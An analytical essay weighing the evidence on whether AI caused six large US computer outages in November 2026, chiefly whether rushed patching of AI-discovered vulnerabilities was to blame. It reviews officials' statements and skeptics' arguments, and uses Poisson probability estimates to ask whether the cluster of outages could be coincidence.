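# Did AI Cause the November 2026 Outages? The Skeptics' Case and the Evidence

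## The six outages and four ways AI could have been involved

Between 12 and 17 November 2026, six large computer failures in the United States interrupted email, air traffic, banking, an airline, a classified intelligence network and Apple's online services. The companies and agencies said they had no evidence of a cyberattack. Bank executives and the National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly told members of Congress that rushed repairs of software flaws found by AI had caused the outages. Skeptics, including the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, replied that the causes were mundane. It is hard to tell who is right, partly because "AI caused the outages" can mean at least four different things.

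### Six days in November

Microsoft 365, Microsoft's package of email and office programs, failed on Thursday 12 November. Outlook email and the Teams chat and meeting service stopped working in more than 70 countries for almost 24 hours, according to *‘The whole internet screams at once’* (Gioino, 2026). It was the largest outage that Downdetector, a website where people report service failures, had recorded since Amazon's cloud business went down in October 2025.

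On Friday the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, issued a nationwide ground stop, an order that keeps aircraft from departing. The trouble began at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, according to the FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop* page. It disrupted radar feeds and communications with aircraft at 17 of the agency's 22 en-route control centers, according to Lichtenberg's *Homeland Security chief floats AI as the cause of outages* (2026). The stop lasted more than four hours. Airlines cancelled more than 18,000 flights between Friday and Sunday, according to The Washington Post's *What we know about why everything seems to be breaking at once* (2026).

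Two more failures happened on Monday 16 November. JPMorgan Chase had problems with payments and online banking for hours, and customers of other banks faced delays on transfers involving Chase. United Airlines briefly held departing flights, about 150 according to *AI*, a newsletter post on the outages (Michael Parekh, 2026). United's fault affected applications its pilots use, including the one that supplies an aircraft's final weight before departure.

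On Tuesday the NSA, which collects foreign communications, lost the use of NSANet, its internal classified network, and closed its campus to most staff. The network was working again by 20 November, according to a CNN report linked in Hanna and Muldowney's *Why is Everything Breaking?*. The same day as the NSA outage, Apple's customers temporarily lost access to iCloud, Apple Pay and the App Store, and its employees lost access to some internal tools.

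Six is one of several counts, which range from four to nine. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press article, lists seven because it includes sign-in problems at the hotel chain Marriott. Parekh also counts seven, but with Workday, whose software companies use to manage their staff, instead of Marriott. Nandlall (2026) counts eight in *Eight outages in six days*. *Incidents in the news*, a post on the software failure blog Surfing Complexity, lists nine by adding Workday, Marriott and the AI company Anthropic to the six. Downdetector counts only four, because it defines a large outage as one in which a single company draws more than 50,000 US reports in a day.

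None of these counts is exactly six. The subject tags on *First emails, then flights and banks* (Pavithran, 2026) name six organizations, but include Workday instead of Apple. The six outages described above are those that both the Associated Press and Parekh list, which is a reasonable but somewhat arbitrary basis for choosing them.

The share of outages that trace to AI depends on which outages are counted, and journalists chose those by what made the news. On 17 November alone, Downdetector flagged 67 US services, compared with 16 on a typical day, and most of the 67 are not on anyone's list. NSANet has no public users who could report problems to Downdetector, but it is on the lists because a spy agency losing its network is newsworthy.

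### Vulnerabilities, patches and latent defects

An invented example covers most of the vocabulary. A clinic takes appointments through a website. The search box sends whatever visitors type directly to the patient database, so a visitor who types a database command instead of a name can read everyone's records. This is a vulnerability, a flaw in software that an attacker could use. The clinic's programmer writes a patch, a change to the software that removes the flaw. This patch checks each entry before the database receives it. The check works but makes every search a little slower.

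The website also has an older problem that nobody knows about. It crashes if more than a hundred searches are open at once, and it has never had more than sixty. On the Monday after the patch goes in, slow searches pile up, the number passes a hundred and the site goes down.

The hundred-search limit is a latent defect, a fault that does no harm until a later change or load exposes it. Installing the patch is the triggering change, the one that immediately preceded the failure. The patch successfully fixed the security hole. Even without the patch, the same site could have crashed in a bad flu season because more patients would have been searching it.

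Microsoft's outage looks more like the product of ordinary operating conditions. In its post-incident report (a written account of what failed, when and why) of 20 November, Microsoft (2026) said that planned maintenance, a shift of Teams traffic and peak North American demand had together exposed a latent defect in Windows.

### Four things people meant by "AI did it"

The most alarming possibility is that an AI system attacked the services, whether for criminals, for a foreign state or on its own initiative. Many anonymous people online jumped to an AI doomsday, as Walker (2026) recounted in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, but it is difficult to find a named person who argued for it. Fortune came closest, with a headline about bank accounts and airline tickets "under attack from rogue AI", but Lichtenberg's article beneath it reported no attack. Secretary of State Marco Rubio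 said the government had "zero evidence" of one. The security journalist Zack Whittaker (2026), who has covered big outages for more than a decade, wrote in *Outages keep piling up. Or are we just noticing them more?* that the answer to "is it cyber?" is almost always no. The worry had some basis. The Washington Post noted that the FBI had just warned of criminals using an AI platform called ARTEX to automate parts of their attacks, but nobody has connected ARTEX, or anything like it, to the six outages.

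A second claim is that an AI tool helping to run a service made a mistake. Companies now let AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, change settings and fix faults, and an agent with enough access could take a system down by accident. The best-known version of this claim came from Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin on Fox News on the night of 16 November. "I believe that it's the SI," Mullin said, using the Trump administration's term for AI, short for "super intelligence". Mullin was quoting a technology contact whom the secretary would not name. According to Lichtenberg, the contact's theory was that programs which write code and repair themselves could overwhelm systems unable to keep up. This is one unnamed person's belief, reported second-hand, and it was not tied to any particular outage.

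The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus, who was stranded in Newark for almost 48 hours partly because of the ground stop, told Lichtenberg he had "the same intuition" and doubted that the companies were being candid. Secretary Mullin later gave CNBC a vaguer explanation, blaming new technology pushed on top of very old computer systems, a description that fits many upgrades that don't involve AI.

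The third claim concerns AI's role in writing the code. Tim Allen (2026), in *Yes, all these tech outages are absolutely related*, argues that enthusiasm for AI links the failures indirectly. Allen, principal engineer at the Wharton School's research data service, blames executives who cut staff and rely on language models to write software, officials whose faith in AI has weakened the country's security, and engineers who have stopped checking carefully. Allen admits approving code that deserved a closer look. This is a believable account of how software gets worse, but it only loosely explains the six failures, because executives' enthusiasm for AI would fit almost any outage in 2026.

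Hanna and Muldowney, who write a newsletter critical of AI hype, describe a more specific version in which a company comes to rely on model-written code, the code breaks, and the company cannot fix it. They think this may well have happened, and that the public would probably never find out, since companies have AI investments to defend. But they prefer to explain the outages by technical debt, the accumulated cost of shortcuts that programmers took to save time and never fixed. An organization that has driven out the people who understood its old systems can break them without deploying any AI-written code.

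Liz Fong-Jones, a technical fellow at the software company Honeycomb, rejected the coding theory outright. She told Walker that the outages were cascading failures, a decades-old problem in which one overloaded part pushes its work onto its neighbors until they fail too. That seems right about how the trouble spread, but it explains less about the first fault, which a person or a model had to write.

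The last explanation, which has the most support among officials, is that AI found vulnerabilities, organizations hurried to patch them, and the patches broke things. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that AI-discovered flaws had put "enormous pressure" on governments and companies to make changes faster than their systems could absorb. AI-driven patching here means patching that people do, or hurry, because AI models found the vulnerabilities or could help attackers find them. The patching explanation is the claim that AI-driven patching caused some or all of the six outages.

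The pressure on organizations to patch is well documented. In July, Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) reported that organizations might have only hours to install a fix after a vulnerability became public, down from days or weeks. Microsoft released fixes for more than 600 vulnerabilities that month, a record. A later monthly batch had nearly 1,000, and by then Microsoft had shipped more patches in 2026 than in 2024 and 2025 combined, according to The Stack's *The smallest Patch Tuesday of the rest of your life* (2026).

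Besides these four ways, AI could also have been involved by adding load to infrastructure. Raj Rajarajan, who directs a cybersecurity institute at City St George's, University of London, pointed out that much digital infrastructure was never designed for the computing demands of large AI services. Rajarajan offered this mainly as a reason to expect more such incidents.

### Why ruling out one claim leaves the others standing

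The four claims need different evidence. A finding that nobody broke in is strong evidence against an attack, but it doesn't show whether a language model wrote the faulty line or why an engineer was changing the system that day. Microsoft's statement that its outage did not come from "AI / agents" covers more, since it plainly includes AI tools at work inside the service. It is less clear whether the statement also covers code that an engineer wrote with AI's help. Nor does it explain why Microsoft made the network fix that contained the defect, which it began deploying over the summer. Grantham-Philips and colleagues noted that the company had not immediately explained what the fix was for.

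Separating the claims clears up some of the week's official confusion. In the interview where he made the "SI" remark, Mullin also put the chance that this was not a cyberattack at 98%. Both can be true, because a mistake by an AI tool is not a cyberattack. His assurance that the incidents were "all individually unrelated" is harder to reconcile with a single AI explanation, as is Rubio's statement that one outage had nothing to do with another. But "unrelated" could mean either that no failure set off the next or that the failures had no common cause, a single factor that made several of them more likely. Icy roads, for example, can lead to many separate crashes in one morning. Pressure to patch quickly could work the same way, and the absence of a technical link between Chase and the NSA would not be evidence against that.

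An outage with a "mundane" cause can also have involved AI. Suppose the clinic normally tests a patch for two weeks on a copy of its website, under a normal Monday's traffic. That test would have exposed the hundred-search limit. This time, an AI model found the vulnerability, and the programmer installs the patch the same night, knowing that attackers have similar models. Whoever writes up the crash will accurately describe a slower search and an old limit, without mentioning AI. But without AI, the programmer would have tested the patch first, and the site would have stayed up.

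A real outage fits that story only if the change behind it was a security patch and AI shortened the schedule. An operator who says that an update went wrong has confirmed neither. A recent patch is also weak evidence, because Microsoft alone issued close to a thousand fixes in a month, and almost any failure will happen soon after one. Surfing Complexity found explicit reporting of vulnerability patching for only one of the nine incidents on its list, the NSA's. The NSA called that work "scheduled routine maintenance", which does not suggest a rush. The FAA's contractor, by Parekh's account, was replacing old copper wire, which is a change to a system but is hard to call a patch.

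## What Congress was reportedly told about AI-driven patching

The boldest version of the patching explanation comes from The Washington Sun. By 18 November, the day after the NSA and Apple outages, its reporter Jeff Stein had reported that Wall Street executives and the NSA, in private talks with members of Congress, blamed the week's outages on attempts to fix vulnerabilities that AI had found. Stein cited three people familiar with the talks, according to the long extract in Slashdot's *Bank CEOs, NSA Tell Congress That AI-Driven Patches Are Behind Outages* (2026).

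### Who told whom, and about which outages

According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, the three people also said that banks and agencies now run AI models on their own systems to look for flaws. They said these organizations feel pressure to close the gaps fast because they know attackers have similar tools, and that the resulting fixes temporarily overwhelmed the systems. An unnamed congressional official quoted by Stein said that organizations were pushing through many patches at once, "more than the system was designed for".

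That phrase is ambiguous. "The system" might mean the computers, which don't usually fail because they have received too many patches, although restarting many servers at once to install them can leave too few running. It might also mean a bank's procedure for testing and approving changes, which is largely carried out by people. An engineer would probably have specified which, but the official was summarizing a briefing.

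Slashdot's extract and Stanciuc's retelling also don't name any executive, bank or lawmaker as a party to the talks. The headline refers to "bank CEOs" and the text to "Wall Street executives".

The account is also unclear about which outages it covers. Stein wrote of "this week's" outages, which, read strictly, excludes Microsoft and the FAA, whose systems had failed the week before. Stanciuc, however, lists failures going back to Microsoft's. The extract includes public explanations for only two of the six outages. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and the NSA blamed maintenance. Most likely, the bankers explained the banks' outages, the NSA explained its own, and the headline combined these two narrow claims into a broad one.

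The nearest thing to a confirmation is similarly narrow. Forlini (2026) reports in *'A failure of implementation'* that a spokesperson for Senator Warner's team linked botched patches to the NSA outage and to the "banking outages". As Forlini reports it, the claim does not extend to Microsoft, the FAA, United or Apple. Warner is vice chairman of the committee that oversees the NSA, so his team may have heard the same briefing as Stein's sources, in which case the claim is not independent confirmation.

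Reuters found signs of the same pressure at one major lender, where an anonymous source said the bank was rushing to deal with a wave of recent patches (*Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say*, The Straits Times, 2026). But most large banks were probably rushing to patch that month, including those whose websites stayed up.

The little-known fact-checking site Crosscheck rated the Sun's claim "misleading" in *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress* (2026), arguing that explanations from the FAA, JPMorgan and the NSA contradict it. The JPMorgan and NSA explanations don't necessarily contradict the claim, since a patch can contain a software bug and organizations commonly install patches during scheduled maintenance. The FAA's explanation, which centers on a new router, is a better objection. Crosscheck also rated the broader idea that AI-driven patching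 caused the whole wave of outages "unproven", which seems right.

The explanation for the outages was not much clearer by 24 November. ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes Vasant Dhar, a professor of data science at New York University, as saying that "no one has fully explained anything" beyond the general statement that patches had caused outages.

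### From an AI's discovery to a failed service

Stein's sources described several steps, most of which people outside the talks have also described. In the first, AI models find far more flaws than people used to. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who now works at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, told Reuters that AI lets companies find ten times more vulnerabilities. Forlini cites a CNBC report that Bank of America has hired 1,000 contractors, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff, to patch flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model exposed.

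Attackers can use AI too, which leaves less time to test each fix. Yuval Itzchakov, chief technology officer of the security company A Security, told Reuters that emergency patches now go into core infrastructure within hours, often without the full testing cycle. They also tend to change parts that everything else depends on, such as the kernel, the innermost part of an operating system. A mistake there can disable programs unrelated to the original flaw.

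Many changes then arrive together. Engineers may have tested each patch but not the combination, and when something breaks they have to work out which change to undo. Amit Shah, who founded the software company InstaLILY AI, told Forlini that a model can find a vulnerability in seconds without identifying what else the fix will break. The person who approves the patch "sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches", Shah said. Old equipment makes this worse, because fewer people remember what depends on it.

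To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose one change in 10,000 takes a service down. A bank that makes 100 changes a month can expect such a failure about once in eight years. If AI-found flaws push that to 1,000 changes a month, the bank can expect one every ten months. If hurried testing also doubles the risk of each change, the interval falls to five months. Engineers investigating any one of these failures would find a particular bad change, so AI's part would show up only in how often the failures happened.

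Arun Sundararajan, a professor of technology and operations at New York University, told ABC News that detection has improved dramatically, but "we don't have a correction system that's equally sped up". Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, a nonprofit, acknowledges that staff can't always test every update fully, but thinks the disruption is worthwhile. He compared it to closing a bridge to repair a crack, and hopes that the number of fixes will peak and then decline as companies repair the underlying problems.

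These experts' accounts make the mechanism believable, but they are weaker evidence that it operated in November, because the experts were describing the industry in general and none was giving an inside account of any of the six failures. Several also run companies that sell security or AI products. Nikesh Arora, chief executive of the security company Palo Alto Networks, went further than most and wrote on X that "some of the recent outages" came from a deluge of patches, but he didn't say which ones in the passage Forlini quotes.

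### Counting Microsoft's fixes

The best figures on patch volume are for Microsoft. Its October update fixed about 1,400 vulnerabilities, a record, compared with about 170 a year earlier, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Stanciuc cites. Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Patches Record 1,413 Vulnerabilities, Including Exploited Windows Zero-Day*, counts 1,413, and gHale (2026), in *Patch Tuesday Fixes 1,415 Vulnerabilities*, counts 1,415. September's batch of nearly 1,000 was already about ten times the normal monthly load, according to Krebs (2026), in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*. October's total exceeded the 1,261 vulnerabilities that Microsoft fixed in all of 2020. Microsoft credits language models for the high volume of discoveries, so there is little doubt that AI contributed to the increase in patches.

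Reuters reported more than 1,200 fixes for November, fewer than in October. November's total was nearly 20 times that of the same month in 2025, while October's was only about eight times the previous year's. The November ratio was higher because November 2025 was a quiet month, with a little over 60 fixes if the ratio is right. Krebs's comparison implies a normal load of about 100 fixes a month, which would make October's batch roughly 14 times normal and November's roughly 12 times.

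These tallies come from outside Microsoft. The October counts differ by only two, too little to matter here. The November figure comes from a single security company, Qualys.

Microsoft bundles its Windows fixes, so a customer installs one large update a month instead of hundreds of small ones. The total number of fixes is a rough guide to how much has changed in the update and how much a careful customer should test. It doesn't show how many patches Chase or the NSA installed, or how quickly.

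Most of the fixes weren't urgent either. Krebs counted at least 78 of October's flaws as "critical" and gHale counted 85, but attackers were already using only one of the whole batch. Josh Bressers of the security company VulnCheck told Reuters that 100,000 vulnerabilities had become public in 2026 across software in general, and that attackers were known to have exploited 1,363 of them, or about 1.4%. In principle, most patches could therefore wait for proper testing. Nobody knows in advance which flaws attackers will choose, and AI may help them choose faster, but organizations still decide for themselves whether to rush every patch.

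The timing fits only loosely. Microsoft normally releases its monthly batch of patches on the second Tuesday, which in November was the 10th, two days before the first of the six outages. But the biggest batch came out a month earlier, so volume alone doesn't explain why six failures happened within six days.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real Reason Why Everything Seems to Be Crashing*, Adam Segal, who runs the think tank's digital policy program, notes that researchers using AI had just found major bugs in PHP and Java, programming languages that thousands of businesses and governments depend on. A serious flaw in such a widely used language could make many organizations rush to patch in the same few weeks. That would explain a cluster of outages better than a steady rise in Microsoft's totals does, provided the affected organizations were patching those languages.

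Segal is more cautious than his title suggests. He writes that all the public evidence suggests the outages were unconnected and had different technical causes, and he calls AI's indirect role a matter of "speculation". His suggested motto for the period, "move fast and fix things, but still break them inadvertently", describes a general risk that may or may not have affected any of the six operators.

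### What officials said in public

While Stein's sources were describing private talks, officials were saying something similar publicly. Jay Clayton, who oversees the NSA and the other US intelligence agencies as Director of National Intelligence, said in an interview on 17 November that officials had looked closely at the outages and ruled out cyberattacks. They believed the disruptions had occurred because companies were patching vulnerabilities "on much larger scale" than before, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*. This explanation is close to the Sun's account and comes from a named official, and it weakens the idea that officials were more candid in private.

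Clayton was more careful the next day, when he testified to the House Homeland Security Committee. He called the failures "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes", according to The Straits Times' *As criticism mounts, Trump administration says tech outages not coordinated* (2026). "Associated with" is weaker than "because", and "technical changes" could include installing a new router. Matishak's *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech* (2026) reported that Clayton also told the committee the rate of patching and upgrading was increasing, which he attributed to advances in computing and applications. He added that networks which mix old and new equipment are hard to upgrade. Clayton described faster patching as a general trend and did not say how much it contributed to each outage.

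At the same hearing, Homeland Security Secretary Mullin said the administration would hold a call with companies about warning customers before upgrades. The plan suggests that officials actually believed system changes were the problem, but it is equally consistent with those changes being ordinary upgrades or security patches.

Secretary Rubio, who was traveling in the Philippines with President Trump, said there was no information that the outages were related and that they were "different in their causation", according to *Rubio says 'zero' information that US outages are linked* (Price and Cooper, 2026). He also told reporters in Manila that companies' patching was at times "creating short-term disruption in the way the system works", which seems at odds with his other remarks.

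Rubio's statement and the Sun's account can both be true if the pressure to patch was a common cause of otherwise separate failures. They conflict if the Sun meant that patches for AI-found flaws brought down every system on the list, but Rubio's statement is compatible with the narrower claim about the banks and the NSA.

These statements tended to lose their qualifications when others repeated them. The White House's *No Indication of a Cyberattack* (2026) summarized the administration's position as an absence of evidence for an attack. Conservative HQ, a partisan website, summarized the same position in its own *No Indication of a Cyberattack* as "separate incidents caused by companies patching vulnerabilities and upgrading outdated systems". In the ABC News headline, officials also say that the push to fix vulnerabilities caused the outages, but the quotations from Clayton and Rubio beneath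 it are weaker.

Senator Warner was the most explicit about AI. He wrote on X that AI was making it possible to find vulnerabilities "across enormous numbers of systems at unprecedented speed". In his *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Statement on Network Outages* (2026), issued on 17 November, he said he understood why Americans were worried about the failures and described the strain that hurried, sometimes simultaneous fixes put on systems never built for them. He said the evidence so far pointed toward "legitimate efforts to secure our systems".

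He called this assessment preliminary. IANS's *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far* (2026) pointed out that he named no affected systems, gave no technical findings and did not establish a common cause. His description of systems not built for so many changes closely resembles the line from Stein's unnamed congressional official. Both may have heard the same briefing, or the phrase may have been circulating in the Capitol that week.

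Warner also has a policy to promote. His office tied the statement to a bill, which he introduced with two other Democrats, that would require safety testing of advanced AI and reporting of serious incidents. *Warner on recent tech outages* (Thompson, 2026) reports that two days later he still rejected the idea of an AI-generated attack while calling for federal regulation. *Sen. Mark Warner doesn't believe rogue AI or a foreign actors* (Walsh, 2026) reports that he also wanted a law requiring companies to disclose AI vulnerabilities. An explanation that involves AI helps the case for his bill more than a router failure would, though that doesn't make him wrong about November.

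### How far to trust the private account

The Sun's account passed through several people before it reached readers. Engineers investigated a failure and told their superiors. Executives and agency officials then told members of Congress, and three people familiar with those conversations told Stein. Details can drop out at every stage, so even if nobody lies, "We were installing a security patch when the network failed" can easily become "AI patches caused the outages".

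The number of retellings matters less than what the original speakers could have known. A bank's chief executive can find out what the bank's engineers were installing on Monday morning. The NSA can do the same for its own network, and its part of the account deserves the most weight because Clayton separately connected that outage to maintenance involving PHP. Neither would normally have seen inside Microsoft's network or the FAA's. The NSA might have learned something about them from other agencies, since the FBI said its cyber teams had been involved in the investigations "from day one", but those teams were looking for intruders rather than rushed patches.

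The public statements add less support than their number suggests, because they may come from only two sources. Clayton oversees the NSA, Warner's committee hears from it, and Rubio is also the national security adviser, so all three could have been repeating what the NSA told them. The banks are the second source, and they publicly blamed a software bug without saying whether it arrived in a security patch.

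Both the banks and the NSA had reasons to prefer this explanation to plain error. Breaking a system while protecting customers from AI hackers sounds better than simply breaking it, and the explanation shifts some of the blame to the companies that build the models. It may also draw attention away from years of underinvestment. John Cosgrove, head of the security advisory firm Walden Advisory, told Reuters that banks had used AI to pursue short-term efficiency and cut costs, and had built up a "technical deficit" that the faster pace of change was now exposing.

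But an organization that admits to rushing patches also admits that it had many open security holes and changed important systems without enough testing. That is awkward for a bank and worse for a spy agency, and it would be a good reason to tell Congress about the patches in private and say only "software bug" or "maintenance" in public.

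## The Cato Institute and other skeptics

Several skeptics published before anyone had reported the private talks with Congress. They were mostly arguing against the popular theories at the time, rogue AI and cyberattacks, so their arguments often don't address the patching explanation.

### Cato's case for competition

The Cato Institute's contribution was a blog post on 17 November by Nicholas Anthony, who writes about money and banking for Cato. *When Systems Go Down, Competition Matters* (Anthony, 2026) recommends that policymakers who want sturdier systems treat competition as "a form of infrastructure in its own right".

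The post's advice is about limiting the damage from outages. Neither its title nor its summary mentions AI or says what caused any of the failures. A customer locked out of one bank's app is better off with an account at a second bank, whether a hacker, an AI agent, model-written code or a rushed patch took the app down, so the advice is compatible with all four kinds of AI involvement. Other skeptics argued more directly for the separate claim that the causes were mundane.

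Competition can work like infrastructure only if some outages are unavoidable, since otherwise it would be simpler to prevent them. That is easy to accept, but customers must also be able to switch during an outage. A shopper can use a plastic card when Apple Pay fails, but an office that keeps its mail and documents in Microsoft 365 can't move to a rival for the afternoon. Air traffic control and the NSA have no competitors. Competition could have reduced the harm from at most three of the six outages, those at Chase, United and Apple.

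The rival also has to be working, and AI-driven patching would matter to Cato's argument here because competing companies often run the same operating systems, databases and programming languages. If a flaw in one of these makes every bank rush to patch it in the same week, a second account may not help. *Patch Me If You Can* (Kuo, 2026) reports that customers of Chase, Bank of America, Wells Fargo, U.S. Bank and Truist all had problems reaching their accounts on 16 November. Some of the problems at the other four banks may have come from transfers involving Chase. Either way, the five competing banks did not give the public five independent ways to reach its money.

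Anthony was probably not replying to the bank executives and the NSA. His Cato post went up at 1:49 p.m. on the Tuesday. The same day, Nicole Perlroth, a former New York Times cybersecurity reporter, wrote a long thread on X about the failures, and her list already included that day's NSA outage. Raw Story's *Cyber expert's ominous 'world is ending' answer on outages spooks Washington* (2026) says new reporting supported her "hours later". If that reporting was the Washington Sun's, as seems likely, it came out after Anthony's post.

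### Doubts about AI and the ground stop

Ben Recht, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, was stuck in an Orange County airport for about six hours on the Friday of the ground stop. In *Overwhelming The Old System*, Recht (2026) doubts that AI was responsible, because the outage can be explained by a contractor putting a faulty router on an outdated network. Recht thinks people wanted to blame AI because it would have been a more exciting explanation.

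Recht also finds it odd that left-leaning friends suspected AI so quickly. An AI that could ground every plane in the country would be impressive, so blaming AI credits the technology with more ability than the official account does. The router explanation raises more mundane issues, such as the price and secrecy of federal contracts and reported cuts to the workforce meant to supervise them. Recht cites Kevin Baker's remark that people find it easier to fear a futuristic doomsday than to face their inability to keep the present stable.

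Recht has a very low opinion of the officials in charge and complains that they left stranded travelers to piece the story together from anonymous sources. But the router explanation comes from the press conference those same officials held the next day. Their account does name a contractor, a place and a mechanism, all of which investigators can check, and nobody offered comparable details to support the rogue AI explanation.

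For this one outage, Recht's argument also counts against the patching explanation, since a contractor replacing copper wire was hardly fixing a software flaw.

*AI Probably Didn't Cause the National Ground Stop* (Greenwood, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion more cautiously. On the evidence available by 17 November, Faine Greenwood thought it unlikely that AI had "directly" caused the ground stop, which leaves room for an indirect role. In the rest of the post's title, Greenwood blames Big Tech for the fact that nobody believes AI probably didn't cause it.

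The disbelief was widespread. According to The Washington Post, Senator Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, wrote on X that Americans "feel like they're not getting the whole story" and that he felt the same way. Companies that have promised for years that AI will run everything have little right to complain when people believe it already does. But public distrust reflects the companies' reputation and isn't evidence of what failed in the FAA's network.

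Rob Archer (2026) points out that computer networks crashed often before language models existed, almost always because of human error. Archer made the point in *Blame It On the Robots*, a newsletter post of 15 November answering people on social media who blamed AI for the Microsoft outage, the ground stop and a riverboat crash in New Orleans.

The history is right, but it doesn't rule out AI-driven patching. The clinic's programmer who skipped the testing made a human error too.

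### How unlikely were six outages in six days?

The skeptics who looked at the whole week argued instead that the timing was chance. John Herrman wrote in New York magazine that the cluster was probably a "lumpy coincidence", according to Mathis (2026) in *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?*. Random events often cluster. Someone who tosses a coin 200 times will almost always get at least six heads or six tails in a row, which will look suspicious to anyone who sees only that run.

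A calculation shows the limits of this argument. Suppose prominent outages happen independently, at a steady average rate of one every six days. The number in a six-day period then follows the Poisson distribution. If the average is *m*, the chance of exactly *k* outages is *e*^−*m* × *m*^*k* / *k*!, where *e* is about 2.718 and *k*! means 1 × 2 × … × *k*.

With an average of one outage, the chance of none is 36.8%, and the chance of exactly one is the same. The chance of two is 18.4%, three 6.1%, four 1.5% and five 0.3%. These add up to about 99.94%, which leaves a 0.06% chance, or about 1 in 1,700, of six or more. On that figure, coincidence looks like a very implausible explanation.

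But people chose the six-day window of 12 to 17 November only after they noticed the outages. A year has about 61 non-overlapping six-day windows, and a cluster in any of them would have started the same argument. If *p* is the chance of a cluster in one window, the chance of at least one cluster in the year is 1 − (1 − *p*)^61, or about 4%.

Even that is too low, because a cluster can straddle the boundary between two windows. If the six days can begin at any moment, the chance is about 14%. The same steps for busier averages give these results:

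| Average outages per six days | Six or more in one chosen window | At least once in 61 fixed windows | At least once in a year, starting at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06% | 4% | 14% |
| 2 | 1.7% | 64% | 95% |
| 3 | 8.4% | over 99% | almost certain |

The averages are illustrative, and the answer depends almost entirely on which one is right. If the average is one outage every six days, the week was unusual enough to need some explanation, but if it is two every six days, the United States should expect a week like it in most years.

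The true average is hard to find because "prominent" has no fixed meaning. The largest failures are rare. CU Boulder (2025), the University of Colorado's news site, cites Reuters as calling the Amazon outage of October 2025 the biggest internet disruption since the 2024 outage involving the security company CrowdStrike. Microsoft's outage was the largest on Downdetector since Amazon's. These three outages occurred over about 28 months, roughly 14 months apart on average.

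The ground stop was rarer still. Greenwood notes that it was the longest nationwide one since the attacks of September 2001. Counting all six outages equally therefore hides the oddest part of the cluster, that two record-breaking failures came on consecutive days. If a failure on Microsoft's scale happens once every 14 months, the chance that one falls within a day of a given ground stop is about 0.7%. But that figure has the same weakness as the 0.06% figure, because many other pairs of rare events would have seemed just as striking.

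Better counts exist for AI services. ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026), a post on the IEEE Communications Society's technology blog, summarizes an analysis of Downdetector data that covers chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude and the cloud platforms of Amazon and Microsoft. AI platforms had 6 days of high disruption in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, so the average per six days rose from 0.4 to 3.4. If such days were independent, the chance of six or more in a given six-day window would have risen from about four in a million to 13%.

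These are mostly different services from the six, so the figures don't directly apply to them, but they show how quickly a base rate can go out of date. Someone who judged AI services in 2026 by their 2025 record would have found a fairly ordinary week suspicious. The analysis attributes the rise to fast growth, failures at cloud providers and complicated work by AI agents, none of which involves patching.

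It is also doubtful that outages at different companies are independent. Tauschek's *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* describes an earlier cluster, on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all confirmed interruptions within the same few hours. Outside monitoring also detected a shorter spell of failures in Google's Gemini. Such clusters may not be coincidences. When one chatbot fails, for example, its users may crowd onto the others and overload them.

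A cluster of outages is evidence of some common cause. Suppose prominent outages average two every six days in normal times and four when a shared factor is at work. The chance of six or more in six days would then be 21% with the shared factor and 1.7% without it, so seeing that many would multiply the odds of a shared factor by about 13.

The arithmetic is the same whatever the factor is, so the cluster can't show that the factor was AI. Hurried patching is one candidate. The calendar is another, because many large companies stop changing their systems before Thanksgiving, which fell on 26 November, and push their remaining work into the weeks before it. That could cause many updates to fail in mid-November without any AI. Nobody has shown that it did, but it is a possible explanation besides coincidence and AI-driven patching.

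### How the news made the list longer

In *Outage Chaos*, a post for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Grant and Hoffman-Andrews (2026) observe that outages are nothing new and ask why so many big ones "seem" to be happening together. Part of the answer is that reporters look harder for outages after the first few. Microsoft's failure and the ground stop would have been national news in any week. By the following Monday, outages were a running story, and editors could add smaller failures to it.

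A second calculation, also using invented numbers, illustrates how large this effect might be. Suppose three medium-sized outages happen every six days, and national newspapers normally report one of them. With normal coverage, the chance of four more appearing in the news in the four days after the Microsoft and FAA outages is about 0.5%. If newspapers start to report every such outage, the chance rises to about 14%, nearly 30 times as high, even though computers are failing no more often.

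The lists from that week show that people were deciding what belonged to the pattern as they went along. On 15 November, at least the people Archer was answering counted the riverboat crash as part of it, but the crash then disappeared from the usual lists. *More Outages Today, Still No Evidence of Cyberattacks* (Sexton, 2026), a post on the conservative site Hot Air, has keywords for a glitch at the broker Charles Schwab and for an outage of Microsoft Teams, which had already been part of Microsoft's failure the week before.

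Kuo's list includes an attack in which hackers put code for stealing credit card details on the websites of 178 organizations. *Outages are now a strategy problem* (Neely, 2026) reports that they got in through a single compromised supplier, Optimizely. The attack was on the list because it happened in the same fortnight and involved computers. It took a different form from the six outages, and the authorities have not found an attack behind any of them.

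Attention explains some of the six outages better than others. United held its flights for about 90 minutes and Apple's services came back the same day, so in a quiet week both stories might have been covered only in the business pages. A long failure at the country's largest bank and a spy agency sending most of its staff home would have drawn national coverage anyway.

Downdetector's figures are a partial check, because journalists don't choose them. The site flagged about four times as many US services on 17 November as on a typical day. But the figures depend on people reporting problems, and people are more likely to visit an outage website when outages are in the news. Some also blame the wrong company. For example, a person who can't sign in to an app with an Apple account may report the app. Even so, attention and misplaced blame are unlikely to account for the whole increase.

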